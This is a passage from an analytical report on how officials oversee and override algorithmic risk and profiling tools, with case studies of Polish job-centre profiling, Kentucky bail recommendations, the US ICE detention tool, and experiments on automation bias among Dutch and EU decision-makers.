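Two studies examine why counsellors so rarely overrode the tool. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. This reluctance depended on policy and on how offices were run. Some counsellors worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

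In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) used a mixed-methods study of the same tool to develop this into a general framework. The framework groups the influences on oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It responds to earlier research that explained over-reliance mainly by the limits of human cognition and paid little attention to the conditions in which caseworkers review decisions.

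Evidence on the Polish tool fits all four headings. On policy, the ministry gave counsellors the final say but also demanded uniform results. The way the offices were organised produced the caseloads, and some interviews took place in shared rooms without privacy. On professionalism, Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, argues that training put too little stress on the tool's role as an aid to judgement. Staff would say they could not help someone because the profile did not allow it, although they had assigned that profile and could change it. The technology contributed the fixed answers, the required justification and the warning.

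Some of this evidence is hard to explain by automation bias alone. The offices used identical software, but AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. Something local must account for that difference. The workarounds also count against bias as the only explanation, because a counsellor who works around a result has already noticed something wrong with it.

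The counsellors' critical attitude is weaker evidence. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. But the most common complaint, from 87.8%, was about the types of help tied to each profile. A counsellor can agree that someone belongs in the third profile and still object to the help tied to it. Low trust does not rule out automation bias either, as the students in Skitka's NASA experiment showed.

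Context can also contribute to bias, since a counsellor with 15 seconds per question is likely to accept whatever the screen suggests. The best way to separate the effects of context and bias would be to drop the written justification in some offices and compare their override rates with the rest, but every office in Poland had to follow the same procedure. A simpler test would use the ministry's data, which covered both the length of interviews and changes to profiles. If counsellors with smaller caseloads changed many more profiles, that would be evidence that workload affects overrides.

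The Polish case therefore supports a modest version of the 2025 study's claim, namely that cognitive bias cannot fully explain why counsellors made so few overrides. Training them to recognise automation bias would have been at most a partial remedy, because it would not have shortened the queue or removed the warning from the screen.

### Disagreement before the score appeared

Counsellors influenced the result more before the score appeared than after it, because they entered 16 of the 24 answers. Having just chosen those answers, they may also have seen little reason to dispute the score.

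In their 2018 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how much discretion this left counsellors. Some read the questions aloud as written, others reworded them, and some skipped questions they thought they could answer themselves. People also gave conditional replies, for instance that they would commute three hours a day or move abroad if the pay was high enough. The counsellor then had to decide whether to count them as ready to do so.

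Homelessness and a criminal record also came up repeatedly as obstacles to work, but neither was among the 22 options. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills when the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to look for a listed problem that accompanied homelessness, such as poor health. Counsellors also described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score.

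A single answer could change a person's profile. Suppose someone's total is 61, including 4 points for registering mainly to get health insurance. The person also wants a job, but the form accepts only one main reason. If the counsellor enters looking for work instead, the total falls to 57 and the person moves from the third profile to the second. The counsellor then accepts the recommendation, and the ministry's statistics show no override.

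Much of this interpretation was unavoidable, and it counts as disagreement only when the counsellor chose an answer for the sake of the result. Counsellors had good reason to do so, because it avoided the typed justification and ministry attention that came with an override. Some may therefore have expressed disagreement through their choice of answers, where nobody recorded it. The 0.58% figure covers only open disagreement, and how much it leaves out is unknown. Individual scores could offer some evidence, since an unusually large number would fall just below the 59-point limit if counsellors were steering people out of the third profile. However, the secrecy of the scoring would have made that pattern less clear, at least in the early years.

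Hidden adjustments are not necessarily better than the tool's own result. A counsellor might decide that a person lacked motivation because they had once turned down job offers, without asking why. The person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked and so could not correct it. The ministry analysed the reasons counsellors typed when they changed profiles in 2014, but it had no such reasons for altered answers.

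Staff could also work around a profile after accepting it. In justified cases, the law let them offer people in the first profile some of the help meant for the second. One manager told employees to use this exception for motivated clients who needed a little training, a practice the manager called "picking raisins", because such clients were likely to find work and improve the office's results.

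### The ruling and the end of profiling

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the profiling rules in December 2016. In its *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r.* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously that parliament had wrongly let the minister decide how profiling worked and which personal data it used, because the constitution requires such rules to be set by statute. The provision giving the minister this power was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published.

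The Commissioner had also objected that people had no adequate way to appeal against a profile, but the Tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal. The minister had pointed out that people could ask the job centre to profile them again, although that meant another interview with the same hidden answers. The data protection authority warned in its submission that the law did not rule out assigning profiles by purely automated means. The Tribunal ruled against the tool because its rules were in the wrong kind of legal act, and its decision did not depend on whether counsellors genuinely reviewed the profiles.

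The Supreme Audit Office, the state's auditor, also criticised profiling. In most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could have led to the wrong profile. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June.

The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. Counsellors can now record answers in free text and no longer have to produce a score. In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify people far from finding work, and all 317 that replied said they could. Several said they could now choose from a wider range of help. One had introduced its own letter codes, with A for the old first profile, B and C for the second, and D for the third.

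## Kentucky bail: a recommendation added to an existing risk score

Kentucky introduced its bail tool in two stages. Judges could already learn whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. Albright (2025) used this sequence in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to estimate how much a recommendation influences judges beyond the risk level itself. Poland's job centres, by contrast, introduced the score and the profile together, so nobody can separate their effects on counsellors.

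### A decision made by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, an officer from Pretrial Services, a state court agency, interviews the defendant in jail and checks their record. The officer then usually phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge.

The judge can require money for release, or can accept either the defendant's promise to return or an unsecured bond, which the defendant owes only after breaking the terms of release. Albright calls the last two options "lenient bail". Money bail is a serious obstacle in Kentucky because the state bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who lack the money cannot pay a company to post it for them.

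During the period Albright studied, the risk level came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, having no verified local address added 2, and a previous felony conviction added 1. A total of up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the level but not the points, so they heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13.

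### What the law changed

The recommendation came from the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463*, a broad criminal justice law that took effect on 8 June 2011. Under the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes on *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released without money bail. The same applies to a moderate-risk defendant, but the court must also consider extra conditions, such as drug tests or GPS monitoring. The law included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

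Judges still made the final decision despite the word "shall". Preston (2011), writing for the state's public defenders a few days after the law took effect, warned that courts might bend it to fit their existing practice.

A judge who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, but according to Albright, a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Judges had to write an order only in narrower situations, such as when they denied a defendant the usual credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail or, under the Kentucky Revised Statutes, when they refused release on certain drug charges. In most cases, then, an override took a few seconds, far less than typing the justification required of Polish counsellors.

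The law also made the risk level a required part of the call. Some judges may not have used it before, so Albright had to correct for the prediction and the recommendation reaching them at the same time.

To follow the recommendation, judges would have had to grant lenient bail much more often. They had been granting it in only 32% of cases, while about 90% of cases scored low or moderate. Albright calculated that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than the scores below 14 that the legislature chose.

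### Comparing risk groups over time

Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period in which the checklist stayed the same. Albright excluded the many minor offences for which the law had also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that would have changed the mix of defendants.

The first comparison is a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in lenient bail among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Anything else that had made judges more lenient towards everyone in mid-2011 would appear in both groups and cancel out. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%.

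The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. Albright found no sign that they were diverging before it, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

The comparison also assumes that high-risk defendants received no new recommendation. Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013) reports that the agency's officers recommended supervised release without money bail for moderate- to high-risk defendants. If they did this both before and after the reform, the comparison still holds, but it measures the effect of adding the legislature's recommendation to an officer's. If they started at about the time of the reform, the high-risk group also received new lenient advice, and the estimate is probably too low.

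### Comparing defendants on either side of a cut-off

A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, but after June 2011 the score came with a recommendation only for the defendant with 13. Albright estimates that lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below this cut-off than just above it.

These defendants also differed in ways other than the recommendation. The judge heard "moderate" for those just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, who were also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, against 40%). Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the later gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

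This subtraction is accurate only if judges used the risk levels as often before the reform as after it. Albright checked this at the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there should therefore reflect the label alone.

| Cut-off | What differs between the two sides | Gap in lenient bail before the reform | Gap after the reform |
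|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Label, felony convictions and, after the reform, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If judges respond to a label the same way whenever they use it, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 suggests they were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. The earlier gap at the upper cut-off therefore includes only about 80% of the label's effect, so subtracting that gap removes too little of the effect.

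Assuming that neither a "high" label nor a felony conviction makes judges more lenient, the full effect of the label at the upper cut-off is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. The missing fifth is then at most 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright (2024) put this figure at 50% in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

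The range of 4.6 to 6.2 does not account for sampling error, and the 80% figure depends on the same short period before the reform. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same formula would give a lower bound of about zero.

Albright's other check, which does not depend on the 80% figure, covers people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. They made up 7% of cases. Judges can see that such people are low risk without a checklist, so hearing the label should make little difference. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the best evidence that the recommendation had an effect separate from the prediction. Hausman's study of US immigration detention cannot separate the two effects, because the predictions and recommendations changed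 at the same time.

### How a recommendation shifts blame

Albright tests whether the recommendation only gave judges information or changed the consequences they face for a mistake. If it only gave them information, it should have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges already had the risk levels. If it changed the consequences, lenient bail should have increased for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. The results fit the second explanation.

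In Albright's model, judges care about their reputations, and only mistaken leniency is visible enough to damage them. The recommendation gives the judge someone else to blame. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had also suggested that a risk tool could in theory give judges "political cover" for leniency.

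The decision rule introduced earlier can express this. L_A is the judge's loss when a lenient release goes wrong, and L_R is the loss from setting money bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. In an invented example where both are 10 and neither choice takes any effort, the judge sets money bail when the chance of trouble is above 0.5. Suppose the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, so that L_A falls to 5. The threshold rises to 10 ÷ (5 + 10), or about 0.67. A defendant whom the judge considers 60% likely to cause trouble would face money bail before the reform but not after it. A judge who feared bad publicity much more than needless detention would have a far lower threshold both before and after.

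Extra blame for a failed override would also raise the threshold, but it is a less likely explanation here. A failed override in Kentucky means money bail for someone harmless, and if that person stays in jail, no one sees the mistake. The recommendation therefore probably worked by making leniency safer for judges.

A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain takes a more visible risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Albright also cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal in 2021 after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

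### Blame or the effort of giving a reason?

Albright's test separates information from costs, but it does not show which cost changed, because effort could produce the same result as blame. If L_A stays at 10 and giving a reason takes the judge 3.3 units of effort, the threshold also rises to about 0.67. Another version of the abstract refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

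The effort of saying "flight risk" on the phone seems too small to explain a 15-point change, even in a call that lasts a few minutes. But a judge may also dislike having to justify a departure from the law to a court officer, a motive closer to avoiding blame than to saving effort.

Other explanations are possible. Some judges may simply have obeyed a statute that specified what they "shall" do. Others may have feared being overturned, since Preston was urging defence lawyers to appeal bail decisions early and often. That would have raised L_R, because a judge who demanded money without justification would have been more likely to face consequences.

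Comparing minor and serious charges could help separate the effect of effort from that of blame. A fixed effort matters less when the judge has more at stake, but halving L_A raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 even if both losses are ten times larger. If effort explains the results, the recommendation should have had much less influence in serious cases than in minor ones. Albright's data include the class of each charge, but the published results are mainly broken down by risk score. The drug charges that required a written order offer another test, because refusing release took more effort for them.

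### Why most judges still departed from the recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac describe the same reform as having little effect. They report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of these defendants, departing from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

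The two studies measure different outcomes. Albright counts defendants for whom the judge did not require money bail at the first decision. Stevenson and Doleac's release rate also includes people who left jail after paying money bail. Together, the studies' figures give a rough picture of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants.

| Outcome | Before the reform | After the reform | If judges had always followed the recommendation |
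|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves jail without money bail | 31 | 46 | 100 |
| Leaves jail some other way, mainly by paying | 32 | 21 | 0 |
| Stays in jail | 37 | 33 | 0 |

On these figures, 15 more people avoided money bail, but about 11 of them would have been released anyway, an approximate number because the studies' samples differ. Judges can also reconsider bail when a defendant has not paid within 24 hours, which further weakens the link between the first decision and eventual release. Avoiding money bail still matters to people who could have paid it, because they keep their money and may go home sooner.

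The findings are much closer when the outcome is the same. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without having to post bail rose 13 points in the months after the risk assessment became mandatory, compared with Albright's 15.

The studies also cover different periods. Stevenson and Doleac follow release rates until 2015 and find that the rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. Albright's data end in June 2013, and the 15-point estimate is an average over the whole period after the reform. It is also measured against high-risk defendants, so it would not capture a later change that made judges stricter with everyone. The recommendation could have kept some influence while the overall release rate fell. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022), 40% of all cases in 2018 ended in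 release without financial conditions, but by then Kentucky was using a different risk tool.

Even on Albright's measure, a recommendation can have a large effect and still be overridden often. The rise from 31% to 46% was a substantial change in what judges did, but they still departed from the recommendation in 54% of cases. They did so partly because the legislature had recommended something so far from existing practice. If it had recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4, judges would have departed from it much less often, even if they were no more deferential.

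Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the resistance to elections, which make judges wary of seeming soft on crime. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. That reform changed much more than risk assessment, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of elections alone.

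Neither Kentucky study shows whether the overrides were mistakes. In a different bail system, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2022). But the Kentucky cut-off was also a policy choice about how much risk to accept, so a judge could agree that a defendant was a moderate risk and still disagree that moderate-risk defendants should be released without paying.

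Stevenson and Doleac call the recommendation a "presumptive default", but it did not take effect by itself, and the defendant stayed in jail until a judge made a decision. Kentucky later introduced a programme that automatically released without bail people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme reduced total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

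## US immigration detention: the release recommendation removed

Whereas Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation to release people, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people facing deportation, removed that recommendation from its software on 5 June 2017. Officers could still release people, but only by overriding the software or when it made no recommendation. The share of people released fell by about half.

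### From interview to recommendation

ICE began testing its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) tool in 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The Obama administration wanted the RCA to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from manuals and rule lists they obtained by suing the government.

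An ICE officer runs the assessment soon after an arrest. The officer asks about vulnerabilities such as serious illness, pregnancy or being a child's only carer, and the software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory. It then scores the person's danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and their flight risk, originally from interview answers about family, housing and work. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports up to 178 questions. A complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, available on Justia, says they can take 30 minutes or more, far longer than the five-minute interviews in Polish job centres.

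In the first version, a score of up to 4 points meant a low risk to public safety, 5 to 11 meant medium and 12 or more meant high. An arrest for drunk driving added 7 points even without a conviction, enough on its own for a medium rating. On the flight scale, having no stable address added 2 points, and having a spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted 2. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind these weights and received none, so there is no public evidence that the ratings predict anything.

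The software originally combined the two ratings into one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". The officer had to say whether they agreed and give reasons if they did not. A supervisor then made the final decision.

As with the Home Office's IPIC, only disagreeing with the recommendation required an explanation. But this applied in both directions, so detaining someone despite a recommendation to release required the same kind of explanation as releasing someone despite a recommendation to detain.

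### How officers' disagreement changed the scoring

ICE revised the tool repeatedly, and the revisions made it recommend detention more often.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Criminal records count for more, so fewer people receive a low security rating |
| February 2015 | Date of entry and similar enforcement priorities replace most flight-risk factors; bond recommendations end |
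| June 2017 | Release recommendations end; referrals to a supervisor fall by two-thirds |

The date when the tool stopped recommending bond comes from *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a report on 33,413 New York cases. An ICE spokesperson contradicted it, telling Vice after the 2017 change that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. Koulish and Evans's date is more credible, at least for the New York office, because they had its records.

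ICE revised the tool in 2014 in response to overrides. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. It quotes a headquarters memo announcing changes to bring the scoring closer to staff's actual decisions and so reduce how often supervisors had to override it.

Officers disagreed with the tool less often under the version in use in 2016 than under a version in use after the 2012 election. The disagreement rate fell from 32.6% to 20.3% in cases with a low security rating and from 17.8% to 1.7% in cases with a high one. Some of this decline may reflect officers getting used to the tool, because disagreement had already halved in the year after the 2012 election without any change in the scoring. But an agency can also lower its override rate by rewriting the tool to match what its staff already do, without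 making the recommendations more accurate or more persuasive.

### Releases before and after 5 June 2017

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses ICE's records of these assessments to measure the effect of the 2017 change. It compares decisions made just before the change with those made just after, a method called *regression discontinuity in time*. This method assumes that nothing else affecting release changed at the same time.

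Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Evans and Koulish estimate that the tool guides at least 350,000 decisions a year. At that volume, a fall of five percentage points would mean about 17,500 fewer releases a year.

After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, including for people it would previously have recommended for release. Even so, officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

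The 5% figure measures the combined effect of several changes. ICE also altered the flight-risk scores when it removed the release recommendation, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. Albright's Kentucky study did not have this problem.

The drop in referrals also matters because, before June 2017, neither release nor detention counted as an override in cases marked "supervisor to determine". Referrals fell by two-thirds to less than 10% of cases, so they made up at most about 30% before the drop. The invented numbers below, for 100 cases in each period, are consistent with Hausman's results.

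| Tool's output | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 25 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Detain | 65 | 0 | 92 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 |

In this example, 10 people lose a release recommendation and 17 lose a referral. Under the old rules, about four people in each group would have been released. Losing referrals could therefore have mattered as much as losing the release recommendation.

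### Why officers rejected release but not detention

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations but almost no detention recommendations. Simple deference to software cannot explain this difference, because it would have led officers to follow both kinds of recommendation. The effort of giving reasons cannot explain it either, because officers had to give reasons in both situations.

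Officers' preferences are a better explanation. Koulish and Calvo found more disagreement with low ratings than with high ones, and they suggest that officers consider a mistaken release worse than a mistaken detention. Fear of blame would have the same effect, and may have influenced Kentucky's judges in this way.

Political events also seem to have affected officers. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers disagreed with an average of 26% of low security ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but with 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. The size of this jump is uncertain, because a statistical model in the same paper puts the average at 7.4%.

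Overall disagreement also rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring had not changed. Koulish and Calvo attribute this to the election, but offices were also getting busier, and the two trends are so closely correlated (0.85) that their effects are hard to separate. Koulish and Calvo had expected heavier caseloads to reduce disagreement, since reading files and writing reasons takes time, so the rise still counts against a simple account of time pressure.

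Officers' preferences can explain which recommendations they resisted, but not why releases dropped suddenly in June 2017. Those preferences are unlikely to have changed nationwide on a single day, so the cause must be either the change to the software or an instruction that came with it.

There is good evidence that agency policy played a part. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed the release recommendation to bring ICE's processes into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). From the start, ICE had told supervisors to override the tool when its recommendation conflicted with their field office's policy on detention and bond. Koulish and Evans found that officers in New York began to depart from the tool's release recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE removed them.

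The supervisors' behaviour also suggests that they were enforcing a stricter policy. After June 2017, the people officers released against the tool's advice included some whom the old version would have recommended for release. Those decisions should have been easier to defend than earlier overrides, yet supervisors reversed them more often.

The tool may still have had an influence of its own. An officer who treated it as a source of information should have trusted it less once it recommended detention for nearly everyone, because its advice no longer distinguished one person from another, but officers hardly adjusted. They may not have noticed the change, or they may have taken the recommendation as an instruction. Hausman does not settle on either explanation, but suggests that officers' lack of independence might be reflected in how rarely they overrode detention recommendations. Hausman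 knows of no setting where judges, who do not answer to a supervisor, override such recommendations so rarely.

All three influences probably contributed. Officers already leaned towards detention, the agency wanted more of it, and the software applied that policy to each case. Hausman's data cannot show how much a written order alone would have increased detention.

### Removing an option as a design choice

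ICE removed the release recommendation in June 2017 without changing anyone's legal powers. Before then, an officer who thought that a low-risk person should go free could often agree with the tool. Afterwards, the same officer usually had to disagree with it, explain why and persuade a supervisor. The extra work and the risk of blame had shifted from detaining people to releasing them. ICE's change allows a comparison between periods with and without the option of release, whereas the UK's tagging tool offers no equivalent comparison because it could never recommend an end to monitoring.

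Removing the release recommendation also meant that detaining a low-risk person, which had been recorded as disagreement when the tool recommended release, now appeared as agreement. The Intercept reports that staff in New York departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time after 2017, but that figure cannot show how many people they would have released under the old version.

The change was also hard for outsiders to see. ICE did not tell detained people their risk ratings or the tool's recommendation, according to The Intercept. Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes openly, as they would if no software were involved.

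### The tool today and the New York litigation

ICE still used the tool in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a June 2024 report by the department's inspector general, which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. The office that oversaw the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not reassigned its work.

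Over those two years, ICE still released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended for detention, or about 3.5%. The inspector general reviewed a sample of these releases and found that staff had not sufficiently justified 71% of them, so the requirement to give reasons cannot have been much of an obstacle. It is unclear whether ICE has since restored the release recommendation.

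The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued in February 2020 over an alleged "no-release policy". They said in their complaint that the New York ICE office had released about 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Hausman gave a declaration supporting the plaintiffs.

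ICE replied that it had no such policy and that officers used their discretion in each case. Judge Alvin Hellerstein relied on the rise in detention rates in finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove otherwise. In March 2020, he barred the New York office from applying stricter release standards than it had used before the June 2017 change.

ICE settled in March 2022 and agreed to decide each case individually, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). Three years later, the plaintiffs returned to court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports their claim that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Biden was president for almost all of that period, so the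 practice did not depend on Trump being in office.

Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs again, concluding that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reports. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, officers must now consider release in every covered case, including bond and remote monitoring, and document their assessment. These terms do not change which recommendations the software can make. ICE must also work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and court monitoring will last an extra day for each day ICE fails to comply.

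## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice too readily

Override rates from real offices reflect the combined effects of the tool, the workload, politics and fear of blame. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice, randomly label it as coming from an algorithm or a person, and count how many follow it. Because the labels are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the label.

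### Dutch teachers and a misleading score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, reported two such experiments from the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants. Their 2023 journal article added a third, with 1,345 civil servants.

Participants decided which schoolteachers should keep their jobs. They saw a score predicting how well the teachers would perform, supposedly produced by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Although the score was only a prediction, a low one worked much like a recommendation to let the teacher go. Participants counted as following the advice if they acted on the low score despite the other evidence.

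Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether more people followed advice labelled as an algorithm's than advice labelled as an expert's, as they should if people trust machines too much. This test is stricter than the usual definition, under which anyone who follows an automated output against the evidence shows the bias. Its advantage is that it sets aside people who would follow advice from any source.

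Neither of the first two experiments found automation bias. Fewer civil servants followed the algorithm (4.8%) than the human expert (8.6%). If each label went to half the sample, about 32 people followed the algorithm and 58 followed the expert, and chance alone would produce such a large gap less than one time in 100. The result resembles algorithm aversion, but the advice was wrong, so the civil servants were right to give it little weight.

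The abstract of the 2023 article describes the civil servants' results as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", which is easy to misread because the prior finding was that there was no automation bias.

More than 90% of the civil servants rejected the advice under either label, so the contrary evidence must have been persuasive. The experiment shows that officials will usually reject a score when they have good evidence against it. It is less informative about cases where the evidence is weak or mixed, where the label could matter more.

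### Who the advice counts against

In the experiment with 904 members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence. When the low score belonged to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, 12.3% of participants followed the advice, compared with 8.6% when it belonged to another teacher. This pattern did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

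The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. If each version went to half the sample, a gap of at least 3.7 percentage points in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Counting only gaps in the predicted direction would halve that figure.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. 5.0% followed advice that counted against a minority teacher, compared with 8.3% for other teachers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, using a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the experiment with civil servants took place soon afterwards.

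The scandal would explain both results, since it gave civil servants reason to distrust algorithms and to watch for discrimination. But both the participants and the date changed between experiments, so the results cannot show which change mattered. Civil servants may have been more careful about discrimination than members of the public even without the scandal, or more inclined to give researchers the answer that looks fair. Repeating the experiment with members of the public after the scandal would have helped separate these explanations. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may have faded since.

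Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *"Just like I thought"* (2023) that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgement.

Following advice one already agrees with is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer is 70% sure that one of two areas needs a patrol, and software using separate information is right 70% of the time. If the software agrees, the officer should be about 84% sure. If it disagrees, the officer should be 50% sure. An unbiased officer would therefore follow every recommendation that matched their own view and could reasonably reject many that did not. The Dutch teacher experiment is a better test of prejudice, because a teacher's ethnic background gave participants no good reason to believe the score.

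### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how human oversight affects discrimination. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not public officials, but the Commission used the results to draw conclusions about oversight under the EU's AI Act.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and asked them to choose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

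One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants in the two AI groups which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion.

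The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Weak influence can have this effect when it always pushes in the same direction. If advice raises the man's chance of being chosen by five percentage points in each of 1,000 evenly matched contests between a man and a woman, men win 550 on average instead of 500. An agency that looked only at how often its staff followed the software could miss this shift.

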